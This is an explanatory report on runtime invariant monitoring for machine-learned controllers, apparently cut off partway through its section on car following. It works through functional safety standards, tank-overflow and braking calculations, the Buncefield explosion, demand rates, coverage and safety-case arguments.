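# Runtime invariant monitoring as a safety argument for learned controllers

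## How a monitored invariant can make an untrusted controller acceptable

Runtime invariant monitoring is a way to keep a machine safe without trusting its main controller. Engineers specify a condition that must always hold, for instance that the liquid in a tank stays below a certain height. A small separate device checks the condition while the machine operates, and takes over from the main controller when the condition is about to fail. Chemical plants have used this kind of protection for decades. It has drawn new interest because many controllers are now built with machine learning. Engineers mostly cannot verify a large neural network as thoroughly as a dangerous machine requires, but they may not need to if the separate device works.

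### Functional safety

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on a system or piece of equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. The definition covers a pressure switch that shuts off a burner but not a guard rail, which has no inputs. The commission publishes IEC 61508, the field's general standard, which other bodies have adapted for specific industries. ISO 26262, for example, adapts it for road vehicles.

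*Functional safety*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes two layers of equipment on a process plant. The basic control system runs the plant from day to day, and its designers normally build it for flexible operation and high production rather than for preventing accidents. The safety system uses sensors and logic to detect a dangerous condition, and a final element, such as a valve, to bring the plant to a safe state. In an example from the IEC, the safety system must open valve Y within 2 seconds when the pressure in vessel X rises to 2.6 bar.

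Either layer can fail in two ways. Random hardware failures come from wear, as when a relay welds shut. Systematic failures come from a mistake in the specification, the software or the maintenance routine. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on occupational safety, notes that a particular combination of inputs or an environmental condition may expose the mistake. Adding a second relay is a good defence against wear, but a second copy of a faulty program contains the same mistake.

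Integrity levels exist because of systematic failures. They are the grades of rigour and reliability that a standard requires of a safety function. IEC 61508 has four, SIL 1 to SIL 4, and ISO 26262 has a similar scale called ASIL. Each SIL corresponds to a band of risk reduction, from a factor of 10 to 100 at SIL 1 up to 10,000 to 100,000 at SIL 4. How much reduction a machine needs depends on its tolerable risk, which the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines as the level of risk that society accepts in a given context. In functional safety, "acceptable" means that some risk remains but is below that level.

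The two layers once ran on separate hardware, and often still do. A mixed-criticality system instead runs functions of different integrity levels on one computer or network. This saves weight and money, but it makes sense only if a fault in a less trusted function cannot corrupt or delay a more trusted one, a property called freedom from interference.

The protective layer enforces an invariant. Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues, in *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (2021), describe invariants as computer-checkable properties that must always hold for a system to count as safe, such as speed limits, limits on joint angles and a maximum time between messages. They fed corrupted messages to robots and other autonomous systems and looked for violations. On one unmanned ground vehicle, 22 of the 27 bugs they found showed up only because an invariant checker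 was running, so a test that looked only for software crashes would have missed them.

A violation found in a test goes into a bug report, but on a working machine something has to act on it. The monitor is the trusted component that checks the invariant at run time and determines what controls the machine. The fallback is the trusted action or simpler controller that takes over when the monitor intervenes. Designs that surround an untrusted component with both are called runtime assurance, which *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes as a common architecture for learning-enabled controllers.

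The untrusted component can be a human pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with an F-16 flight over Arizona in May 2016, in which a student pilot lost consciousness during a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system detected the coming impact and, regardless of what the pilot was doing, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

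### What training changes

A programmer writes a pump controller from requirements, and a reviewer can trace each part of the program back to one of them. A learned controller can't be reviewed this way, because training adjusts its numerical parameters, often millions of them, until the results on data or in trial and error are good enough, and no single parameter corresponds to a requirement. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by researchers and by engineers from firms such as Airbus, Renault and Thales, names two basic differences from ordinary software. A learned component gets its behaviour from data rather than instructions, and learning is a stochastic process, while classical solutions are essentially deterministic.

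The National Academies committee adds that engineers cannot trust a learned model on inputs unlike its training data, that existing methods have difficulty recognising such inputs, and that large networks are too hard to understand for anyone to inspect them for gaps. It also compares the 5 percent error rate considered excellent on ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, with the failure rate of less than one in a billion that safety engineers expect of critical subsystems. The comparison is loose, since an error on one image is not necessarily a system failure, but the difference is large enough to matter anyway. The committee considers it essentially impossible to close the gap by statistical learning alone.

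Retraining makes the problem worse. A reviewer can check which requirements a ten-line code change affects, but a new training run can change every parameter at once, so test results for the old version carry over only weakly to the new one. IEC cites a study by the British regulator of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. The primary cause was the specification in 44 percent of the incidents and changes after commissioning in another 20 percent. The sample is small, but both causes are weak points for a learned controller, because nobody wrote a specification for its parameters and every retraining of a machine in service is a change after commissioning.

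### A tank with a learned pump controller

Suppose a learned controller fills a tank by running a pump. The controller was trained for throughput, and nobody can fully predict what it will do. The invariant is that the level must stay below H = 10 m, where the tank overflows. With the pump at full power and nothing leaving the tank, the level rises at most r = 0.02 m/s. Detecting a high level and closing the inlet valve together take T = 10 s. The level sensor is wrong by at most e = 0.05 m.

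While the valve closes, the level can rise by another rT = 0.2 m, and the true level may already be 0.05 m above the reading. The monitor must therefore order the valve shut when the reading reaches

$$H - rT - e = 10 - 0.2 - 0.05 = 9.75 \text{ m}.$$

In the worst case, the reading is 9.75 m when the true level is 9.80 m, the pump runs at full power until the valve seals, and the liquid stops exactly at the 10.00 m rim. A designer who wants the level to stay strictly below the rim therefore sets the trip point slightly lower.

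The trip point is 9.75 m whether the controller fills the tank smoothly, oscillates, or sends random numbers to the pump, because the calculation does not involve the controller. The drawback is that the controller can never use the top quarter-metre of the tank. A valve that closed in 5 s in total would make 10 cm of that space usable.

The value of r, 0.02 m/s, has to be a property of the pump and the pipe that holds for the worst command the controller could send. If the engineers had instead set r to 0.008 m/s because the level never rose faster than that in the logs, the safety argument would depend on how the controller had behaved, and each retraining would put the number in doubt.

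Hobbs and colleagues give the general form of the reasoning. They distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that satisfies the condition now, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which the system can go on satisfying it for all time under a given control law. A true level of 9.9 m with the valve open and the pump at full power belongs to the constraint set but not to the safe set: overflow is 5 s away and the valve needs 10. In a machine with momentum the boundary also depends on speed. For a vehicle at distance d from a wall, moving towards it at speed v and able to brake at one unit of deceleration, the stopping distance is v²/2, so the safe states are those with

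$$v^2 \le 2d.$$

The monitor has to enforce this inner boundary. By the time a monitor sees the outer one crossed, no fallback can help.

### Seven premises

The tank argument rests on seven premises. The list is this report's own arrangement and does not come from a standard.

| Premise | General statement | In the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Keeping the invariant prevents the harm. | No liquid escapes while the level is below 10 m. |
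| Observation | The monitor measures the relevant variables within a known error. | The reading is within 0.05 m of the true level. |
| Prediction | The assumed limits on how the machine and its surroundings can change are true. | The level never rises faster than 0.02 m/s. |
| Fallback | From every state the monitor permits, the fallback keeps the invariant. | The valve shuts in time and then stops all inflow. |
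| Separation | The controller cannot corrupt or delay the monitor or share a fault with it. | The pump controller cannot move the trip point, hold up the shutdown signal, or fail together with the monitor. |
| Integrity | Engineers can verify the monitor and the fallback to the level the hazard demands. | Tests and analysis show that sensor, logic and valve are reliable enough. |
| Stable demand | The frequency and kind of demands stay as assessed. | The level reaches the trip point about as often, and in the same ways, as the engineers assumed. |

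A demand, in the last row, is a situation in which the monitor must act to prevent harm.

Several of these premises failed together at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators of major accident hazards, describes how petrol was flowing into Tank 912 on the night of 10 December 2005. A gauge displayed the level in the control room and controlled three alarms. An independent high-level switch was meant to close the inlet valves if the level still rose too far. At 03:05 the gauge stuck, and the switch never operated. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof, and soon after six o'clock the vapour cloud exploded. More than 40 people were injured, and the fire lasted five days. Human supervisors ran the filling, so no learned controller was involved, but the protection depended on the same premises.

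Observation had been failing for months, because the gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Integrity was also missing. The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, but the installers seem to have thought the padlock was an anti-tamper device and left it off. As a result, the periodic tests meant to confirm that the switch worked could leave it disabled. Prediction was unreliable too, since the flow in one pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion without the supervisors' knowledge. This was not the decisive fault, because a disabled switch fails at any flow rate. But the same proportional increase in the example tank would raise r to about 0.033 m/s, and a fully working monitor that tripped at 9.75 m would then let the level reach about 10.13 m.

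Separation is harder to judge, because two devices can share a fault through the people who look after them. The switch did not depend on the gauge, which is what engineers usually mean by independence, but one contractor installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the site had no effective system for logging faults in either. A learned controller and its monitor can also share faults more directly. If they share a level sensor, one stuck reading keeps the pump running and prevents the monitor from tripping. If they share a processor, a long computation can delay the shutdown command. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022), which concerns an aircraft, recommends that the assurance layer should be completely independent of the primary control structure.

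A monitor cannot check the specification premise. The tank monitor, for example, does nothing about a leak in the floor. Zizyte and colleagues report that most of the systems they tested had no testable safety specification in their design documents. Even simple limits can be specified incorrectly. In the drone software ArduPilot, they saw the actual speed exceed the limit while each component of the velocity stayed within it. With a limit of 5 m/s, for example, a drone moving at 4 m/s north and 4 m/s east passes an axis-by-axis check but is travelling at 5.7 m/s. An invariant may also be correct but too narrow. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* points out that existing filters mostly deal with collisions, the drivable area and local manoeuvres, and proposes checking whether a command leaves the rest of the mission feasible, including its remaining budget.

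The fallback premise is easy to meet for the tank, because a tank with its inlet shut stays as it is. A car can stop in a safe place, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its fallback must end in something like a loiter circle that it can keep repeating. Hobbs and colleagues explain that when no formula describes the safe set, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the current state and check that the path stays within the constraints and ends somewhere safe. This forecast becomes more sensitive to noise the longer it runs.

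A newer approach trains a neural network to mark the boundary of the safe set. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses formal verification to show that the fallback controller keeps the system inside that boundary, and the resulting filter can wrap an arbitrary controller. But the verification relies on a neural-network approximation of how the machine moves under the fallback, and the filter predicts one step ahead using dynamics that are assumed to be known. The safety argument therefore still depends on an accurate model, even though the controller need not be trusted. Hobbs and colleagues note that when a real system deviates significantly from its model, safety guarantees derived from that model are invalid.

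The scheme's main advantage lies in the integrity premise. The tank monitor only compares two numbers, so an engineer can verify it however complicated the pump controller becomes. The advantage shrinks when the invariant concerns something harder to measure than the height of a liquid, such as the presence of a pedestrian, because a monitor that must recognise pedestrians is itself complex.

### Guarantee and coverage

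If the first six premises hold without exception, the level stays below 10 m for every sequence of commands the controller could send. This guarantee does not depend on the controller's behaviour, so it is no weaker if the training data were poor or the network is impossible to interpret. Hobbs and colleagues state that an assured mechanism keeps the system safe for all time, regardless of the primary controller, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when that controller changes. This is very convenient for a component that its developers want to retrain every few weeks.

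The same authors see runtime assurance as a way to increase confidence in safety, not as a substitute for some confidence in the primary controller. Confidence in the controller still matters because the guarantee does not hold "without exception" on a real machine. Sensors stick and valves jam, so engineers estimate coverage, the share of demands in which the monitor and the fallback prevent the harm. Integrity levels are also statements of coverage. A safety function with a risk reduction of 10,000, at the bottom of the SIL 4 band, still fails in about one demand in 10,000.

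Once coverage c is below 100 percent, the frequency of harm depends on the number of demands per year, D:

$$\text{harms per year} = D\,(1 - c).$$

IEC gives an example in which a fatal accident would happen about once in 10 years without protection. A safety function with a risk reduction of 80, which lies in the SIL 1 band, reduces this to about once in 800 years. Its coverage, the share of demands in which it works, is 98.75 percent. If engineers retrain the controller and the new version runs the tank closer to the limit, producing ten times as many demands, the accident would happen about once in 80 years, even though the monitor, the valve and their integrity level are unchanged.

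The kind of demand matters as much as the number. In an invented example, a monitor prevents the harm in 99.9 percent of slow overfills but only 90 percent of sudden surges. The old controller produces 95 slow overfills and 5 surges a year, which leads to about 0.6 accidents a year. The retrained controller is better at avoiding slow overfills but worse with surges, and produces 25 of each. The monitor is needed half as often, but accidents rise to about 2.5 a year, more than four times the old rate, because the same monitor's coverage has fallen from 99.4 to about 95 percent.

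Demand can also drift without retraining. The COMAH Competent Authority records that throughput at Buncefield had grown fourfold since the late 1960s, and that the gauge's failings had made the site more dependent on the high-level switch. With a learned controller, a software update can change demand overnight, while the engineers' coverage figure still comes from demands that the previous version produced.

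## What the functional safety standards allow

IEC 61508 lets engineers leave the pump controller of the example tank out of the safety system altogether. They don't have to give it an integrity level or show that it makes good decisions. They do have to meet four conditions, which Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To...*, a support page from a maker of industrial controls, reproduces from a summary by IEC:

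- They allow for a dangerous failure rate of the controller above 10⁻⁵ per hour.
- They demonstrate that the controller achieves the rate they allowed for.
- They determine all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes.
- They keep it separate from, and independent of, every safety-related system.

A plant owner cannot claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, about one failure in 11 years, for a controller unless its makers built it as a safety-related system. This applies even to a conventional controller that has run for 30 years without trouble. The limit hardly matters for a learned controller, because few engineers would want to claim a rate that low for one.

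Demonstrating the rate is harder. If a machine runs for t hours without a dangerous failure, and the failure rate is constant, an engineer can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3/t. A claim of one dangerous failure in 100 hours therefore requires 300 hours without one, which takes less than two weeks. A claim of one in 100,000 hours takes 34 years on one machine, or about four months on a hundred machines. After retraining, the test hours mostly have to be accumulated again. A developer who retrains every three weeks and tests each version on one machine gets about 500 hours per version, enough to support a claim of one dangerous failure in about 170 hours.

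Nobody can list all the ways a large network might fail internally, but the engineers don't need such a list for the tank. The pump accepts only commands between off and full power, so they can treat any command in that range, at any time, as a foreseeable failure. This gives them a complete list of failures, but it doesn't show how often each one will occur.

"Dangerous failure" is also an awkward term here. A controller trained for throughput may run the tank close to the trip point, where throughput is highest, and the resulting trips are demands even though nothing has failed. Instrumentation Tools' *Process control systems*, a forum page for instrument engineers, states the rule more usefully: the failure of a control system that is not safety-related should not place a rate of demand on the protective system that its designers did not anticipate. With a learned controller, the same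 limit has to apply to demands it causes while working as trained.

### Integrity levels and the demand rate

IEC 61508 grades a safety function by its probability of failing on demand if demands are rare, and by its rate of dangerous failures per hour if they are frequent or continuous. Instrumentation Tools' *Safety Control Systems* gives the boundary as one demand a year.

| Level | Low demand: probability of failure per demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
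|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the tolerable rate for the tank is 5 × 10⁻⁸ overflows per hour, or one in about 2,300 years, and a conventional controller creates a demand every 100,000 hours. The monitor, together with its valve, may then fail in a share

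$$p = \frac{5\times10^{-8}}{10^{-5}} = 5\times10^{-3}$$

of demands, which is SIL 2. (One demand in 100,000 hours lies exactly on IEC's limit, so a careful designer would assume slightly more. The level stays the same.)

A learned controller that creates a demand every 100 hours produces about 88 demands a year, so the high-demand column applies. In that column, 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour falls in SIL 3.

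Demands have become a thousand times more frequent, but the requirement has risen by only one level. This may be too lenient, depending on how the monitor fails. If a monitor breaks at random, λ times per hour, and stays broken until a yearly test reveals the fault, it is out of action for an average of half a year after each break. Its probability of failing on a rare demand is therefore about λ × 8,760/2, and the SIL 2 figure of 5 × 10⁻³ corresponds to λ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. With a demand every 100 hours, nearly every break is followed by a demand long before the yearly test, so there is about one overflow per break. The overflow rate is then roughly λ, about 23 times the tolerable rate. Reducing it to 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour requires a monitor that breaks less than 5 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. Further increases in demand barely change the overflow rate.

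A blind spot works differently. Suppose nothing in the monitor ever breaks, but it misses one demand in 200 because the level rises in a way its designers did not consider. Each miss leaves the monitor as it was, ready to handle the next ordinary demand and to miss the next odd one. The harm now grows in proportion to demand:

$$10^{-2} \times 5\times10^{-3} = 5\times10^{-5} \text{ per hour},$$

which is an overflow every 20,000 hours and a thousand times the tolerable rate. To stay within that rate, the monitor could miss at most 5 demands in a million, which is stricter than the SIL 4 band for low demand.

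IEC 61508 addresses blind spots as systematic failures, mostly by prescribing techniques for specification, design and testing that become more demanding at higher SILs. The numbers in the table are easiest to establish for components that wear out. A SIL 3 rating is therefore good evidence that the monitor will be working when needed, but weaker evidence that it can handle whatever the learned controller does. That ability matters more after retraining, because the new version may trigger a blind spot that the old one never did.

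### Splitting a requirement in a car

ISO 26262 allows a similar arrangement by letting engineers split one safety requirement between two redundant elements. Its integrity levels run from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest, and a function that needs no ASIL is labeled QM, for quality management. An ASIL D requirement can be split into a C and an A, two Bs, or a D and a QM.

The monitor argument uses the last of these splits. If unwanted steering is an ASIL D hazard, engineers can develop a learned steering controller under ordinary quality management (QM), as long as a monitor with a trusted fallback meets the requirement at ASIL D. This split doesn't reduce the work required on the monitor.

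ISO 26262 requires the two elements to be sufficiently independent, which means ruling out common causes of failure as well as interference. A controller and a monitor in separate memory partitions may be free from interference but still depend on the same camera or power supply. If the engineers cannot show independence, the split is invalid and the controller must also meet ASIL D, which is currently unrealistic for a large network.

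An ASIL depends on how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily a driver could control the outcome. It does not depend on how often the controller makes mistakes, because the hazard analysis assumes that the malfunction happens. This approach is in one respect stronger than the calculation for the tank, because nobody has to defend an estimate of the controller's demand rate. But if a retrained controller produces ten times as many demands, ten times as many will get past the monitor and no ASIL will change.

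*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor of this sort for learned perception. Its framework, FAME, turns formal specifications into a monitor that keeps the network's output within a predefined safe envelope. The paper presents this monitor as a verifiable safety mechanism under ISO 26262 and a concrete path to certification. The claim is plausible for obviously wrong outputs, such as a car that jumps 40 metres between two frames. It is less convincing when the network misses a pedestrian. An empty road is within any sensible envelope, so the monitor can detect the error only if its specification also refers to earlier frames or to another sensor.

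### Harm without a malfunction

A car can also miss a pedestrian when nothing in it is broken. The camera and processor work and the software runs as built, but the network does not recognise a person against low sun. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of a learned estimator for battery charge, explains how three automotive documents divide up safety. ISO 26262 covers systematic faults and random hardware faults. ISO 21448 adds functional insufficiencies, which matter most for systems with complex sensors such as cameras, lidar and radar. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI, and engineers use it with the other two.

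ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality. Most discussion of it concerns the learned function, but it also applies to the monitor, where the consequences can be worse. If the tank's level sensor uses ultrasound, a layer of foam may absorb the echo. The reading may then be wrong by far more than the 0.05 m in the calculation, even though the sensor has no fault for a self-test to find. In that case the observation premise fails, and so does a safety argument that considered only broken sensors.

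Unlike the monitor argument, ISO/PAS 8800 places safety requirements on the learned component itself. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the process. Engineers analyse the AI system for faults and errors that could violate its safety requirements, and use the results to change the design, the data or the requirements. They derive dataset requirements from the AI safety requirements and maintain the datasets through a separate life cycle. Then they verify the AI system against its requirements and validate it again inside the larger system.

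None of this produces a guarantee that holds for every command the controller could send, but it can reduce the number of demands on the monitor, which directly helps a monitor with imperfect coverage. The documents are still changing. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, a planned series of full international standards on the risk from AI errors in road vehicles, entered the work programme on 7 October 2026.

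### Where a learned controller fits in TR 5469

IEC 61508, the general standard, has no such companion yet. IEC (2010) published the second edition of IEC 61508-1 in April 2010, before neural networks were a serious candidate for controlling machinery. The closest thing to an official interpretation of IEC 61508 for machine learning is ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reprints it as an identical national edition. Because TR 5469 is a technical report, it gives engineers information but no binding requirements. According to the report, mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

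TR 5469 sorts each use of AI by its role in the system, the usage level:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A network decides when to shut the valve |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no automatic decisions | A network flags a drifting level sensor for an engineer |
| B1 | Development tool for a function that can make automatic decisions | A tool generates the trip logic |
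| B2 | Development tool, with no automatic decisions | A tool suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The learned pump controller |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A network on a separate computer forecasts sales |

It also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing functional safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, which already exist. No known set of methods is sufficient for Class III. One system can contain several classes. For example, the C++ libraries that run a neural network are Class I, while the trained model is more likely Class II or III.

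The pump controller goes in Level C because the example given for that level is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. At Level D, engineers can apply existing risk reduction concepts to technology of any class, and the AI may keep learning during operation. At Level C, learning has to stop before deployment, and for Class III technology no appropriate set of methods is known, according to the classification table. The usual claim for runtime assurance, that the controller can be anything at all, therefore applies to Level D. A controller that affects how often the monitor has to act is in Level C, even if it runs on its own computer.

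The controller in the tank example should be classified as Level C, because with real sensors and valves the demand rate on the monitor affects the accident rate. Level D could apply only if the monitor's coverage were 100 percent. The monitor would then work for any sequence of commands, so the controller would have no effect on safety, and this would seem to meet the definition's requirement for "sufficient segregation and behaviour control". Elsewhere, TR 5469 suggests using a design change to separate the risks from a hard-to-test AI component, and it describes the result as Level C.

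### Why not verify the controller instead?

TR 5469 gives several reasons in clause 9.2, starting with the missing specification. Another is that engineers can test each risk mitigation separately in ordinary software, whereas training data added to address one risk may affect how the model handles another. In the tank, extra examples of slow overfills might change how the controller responds to a surge.

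Data-driven models are also harder to test. A conventional program's structure usually corresponds to some degree to the structure of the problem, which helps engineers choose efficient tests. Most data-driven models lack this correspondence, so many established testing techniques become inefficient or do not work at all. The models' outputs can look random even when the algorithm is deterministic. Even after a thorough analysis, real-world conditions may drift away from the training data.

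A trusted monitor spares engineers most of this work because they no longer have to show that the controller behaves correctly. They still have to estimate the demand rate the controller places on the monitor, and the same difficulties make that estimate unreliable. Drift can also make the monitor itself wrong. In one example from TR 5469, a model judges how close a worker may come to a machine, and someone later increases the machine's speed. The distance sensor and the process stay the same, but the safe distance changes. A hand-written monitor with a fixed distance limit would be wrong for the same reason. In the tank example, this is equivalent to r increasing without anyone recalculating the trip point.

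### Switching and supervision

The drafters prefer an architecture that tolerates failures to improving the AI alone, and clause 10.2.2 describes monitors that detect problems and switch to a backup. A monitor can check whether the controller's inputs resemble the training data, but this is hard for high-dimensional inputs such as images, where simple limits on each value are unlikely to reveal gaps in the data. It can also compare the output with a known boundary, which catches a bad command whatever caused it, or use a boundary that changes with the machine's state. The network's own confidence is an unreliable signal because classifiers often fail silently, with outputs that are both wrong and confident.

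For a machine with inertia, TR 5469 adds that the decision to switch must come while the backup can still reach a safe state without breaking the constraint. This requirement is the most explicit statement of the fallback premise in these documents. It sets the inner boundary that Hobbs and colleagues call the safe set. The clause also permits a learned monitor if the developers can justify that it is independent of the main system. However, a learned monitor reintroduces the verification problems of clause 9.2, which the monitor was supposed to avoid.

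Clause 10.2.3 describes a supervision function, which engineers sometimes call a safety cage, that restricts the controller continuously rather than only when a problem arises. A crude cage is safe but restricts the controller more than necessary. For example, if a vehicle must always be able to stop within 2 units of distance, a fixed speed limit of 2 units is enough, but it also applies when the nearest wall is 100 units away. With limits like that, the output starts to follow the limit, and the learned controller adds little.

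The better method computes an invariant set, a set of states that the machine can be kept inside, and restricts commands according to how close the machine is to its edge. Control engineers do this with barrier functions. For the vehicle approaching a wall, with full braking equal to one unit of deceleration, a suitable function is

$$h = 2d - v^2,$$

which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. If a is the commanded acceleration towards the wall, so that full braking is a = −1, then h changes at the rate

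$$\dot h = -2v(1+a).$$

The supervision function lets h shrink only in proportion to what is left of it, requiring ḣ ≥ −γh for a constant γ that the designer chooses. While the vehicle is moving towards the wall, this gives a limit on the command:

$$a \le -1 + \frac{\gamma h}{2v}.$$

With γ = 0.5 and a speed of 2, h is 16 at a distance of 10, and the controller may accelerate at up to 1. At a distance of 4, h is 4 and the controller must brake at 0.5 or harder. At a distance of 2, h is zero and it must brake fully. The learned controller may choose any action within these limits, which are calculated without reference to it.

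Full braking at the boundary holds h at zero but does not raise it. TR 5469 notes more generally that these sets do not actively bring a system back towards safer regions, so engineers often use the barrier to trigger a conventional stabilising controller. The guarantee also holds only if the worst-case input is limited. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver half a unit, the stopping distance doubles from v²/2 to v², and a vehicle at h = 0 hits the wall. The clause makes the guarantee conditional on the limit but gives no method for justifying that limit. This is a small omission for a brake on a test bench, but justifying a limit on the behaviour of other road users is most of the problem.

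### Annex A and the successor document

Annex A of TR 5469 comments on how each software technique listed in IEC 61508-3 applies to Class I AI elements. Coding standards suit the libraries underneath a network but are very difficult to apply to the model. Formal proof is hardly possible for a whole AI application. Monitoring is one of the techniques that can still be applied. The monitor may share a computer with the monitored function if the two are independent, or it may run on a separate one.

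Two of the annex's comments matter for the monitor argument, even though the annex does not cover learned models. The first is that a requirement to detect every pedestrian is hard to trace, because someone has to define a pedestrian, and a person in a wheelchair may not fit the definition. The annex contrasts this with IEC 61496, a standard for protective equipment on machines, which defines person detection through measurable quantities, such as the number of pixels or samples that return a value within tolerance. A monitor designer has good reason to copy that approach, but the monitor would then protect only people who produce enough of those pixels or samples.

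In the other comment, the drafters expect developers to plan for foreseeable changes to a model, with a protocol for making them, an analysis of their impact and, depending on the result, revalidation of the complete system. This is compatible with the view of Hobbs and colleagues that the assurance mechanism needs no new verification when the controller changes, provided the impact analysis covers demand on the mechanism. Retraining the controller does not affect the proof that the valve shuts in time, but it invalidates the estimate of how often, and in what circumstances, the valve has to shut.

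ISO and IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, with parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to the proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the specification is needed because existing general standards do not comprehensively address AI in safety-critical systems, which makes AI hard for industry to adopt. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series, according to BSI. The committee registered part 1 in its work programme in May 2024. The comment period on a committee draft of part 3, the examples, closed on 11 April 2026, so that part was still some way from publication.

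DIN, the German standards body, says the scope of part 1 includes using non-AI safety functions to ensure the safety of a system that uses AI. This is the monitor argument, and part 1 is to contain requirements where TR 5469 has only descriptions. Engineers will use part 1 alongside IEC 61508 and other existing functional safety standards. Aviation has its own standard practice for runtime assurance, ASTM F3269.

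### The argument written out

A safety case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe, set out so that other people can challenge the reasoning. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the London consultancy Adelard, wrote a set of safety case templates for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, including one for a monitor around an autonomous system with a machine-learning component. They intend the templates as a starting point rather than as forms to fill in.

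The notation's three main elements are claims about properties of the system, factual evidence, and arguments that connect the evidence to the claims. An engineer breaks a vague claim into more precise ones until evidence can directly support or refute each of them. Every such step needs a side claim to justify it. The notation also includes defeaters, which are reasons a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim, while an undercutting defeater only removes the grounds for believing it.

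An engineer could write the tank's argument in this notation. The top claim, that the tank is adequately safe, is too vague to support with evidence, so the engineer would replace it with the more precise claim that the tank overflows at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour with the learned controller in charge. Since overflows per hour are D(1 − c), the engineer would calculate this bound from two claims, one about the demand rate D and one about the coverage c. The coverage claim rests on the first six of the seven premises.

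| Premise | Where the standards state it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | IEC 61508 ties each safety function to a specific hazardous event | How to specify a harm with no simple measure, such as hitting a pedestrian |
| Observation | IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 for faulty sensors, ISO 21448 for working sensors that mislead | How large an error to assume in conditions nobody has tested |
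| Prediction | TR 5469 makes the guarantee depend on a limited worst-case input | How to justify the limit, especially for people and traffic |
| Fallback | TR 5469 requires a reachable safe state when the monitor switches | What to do where no state is safe for long |
| Separation | IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 both require independence | Little, for a hand-written monitor with its own sensor |
| Integrity | The SIL and ASIL schemes | How to reach a high level with a learned monitor |
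| Stable demand | IEC 61508 requires a demonstrated rate, and TR 5469 places a controller that changes it in Level C | Whether coverage stays the same when the mix of demands changes |

The side claim for the calculation is the weakest part of the argument. Multiplying D by (1 − c) is valid only if c applies to the demands that D counts. After retraining, c still describes the old version's demands. This mismatch is an undercutting defeater, because it removes the calculation's support for the claim that the tank is safe without showing that the tank is unsafe. The support is lost even though the monitor still has its SIL rating and the facts about the valve have not changed.

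Meeting IEC's four conditions does not remove this defeater. An engineer can demonstrate the new demand rate, list every failure mode and keep the two systems fully separate, and still have a coverage figure based on the old mix of demands. To remove the defeater, the engineer would have to measure coverage again on demands that the new version produces, or prove that coverage is the same for every kind of demand. The tank comes close to having such a proof because its trip point already assumes full pump power. A monitor that has to recognise objects or predict traffic usually does not come close. Researchers have measured a change in coverage after retraining a driving controller.

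## Car following with a distance rule proved in advance

Traffic is much harder to predict than a tank, but following the car ahead without hitting it is simple enough for a mathematical proof. If both cars stay in one lane, the situation can be described by the gap between them and their two speeds, and braking follows basic physics. Researchers have used this task to build the strongest version of the monitor argument. They model the two cars, prove that a rule prevents every collision in the model, and derive the monitor from the proved model.

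### The minimum distance

The distance rule is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They considered test mileage an impractical way to show that a self-driving car is safe. Human driving causes about one death per 10⁶ hours, and they expect society to demand a rate of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour from a machine. Demonstrating that rate by driving would take around 10⁹ hours, or thirty billion miles, for each version of the planning software.

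RSS doesn't promise that a car will never be in an accident, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them from driving into it. It aims for a car that never causes one. The legal duty of care lets drivers make reasonable assumptions about what other people will do, and RSS turns those assumptions into numbers. For one car following another, there are four:

- ρ, the rear car's response time
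- a, the most it accelerates during that time
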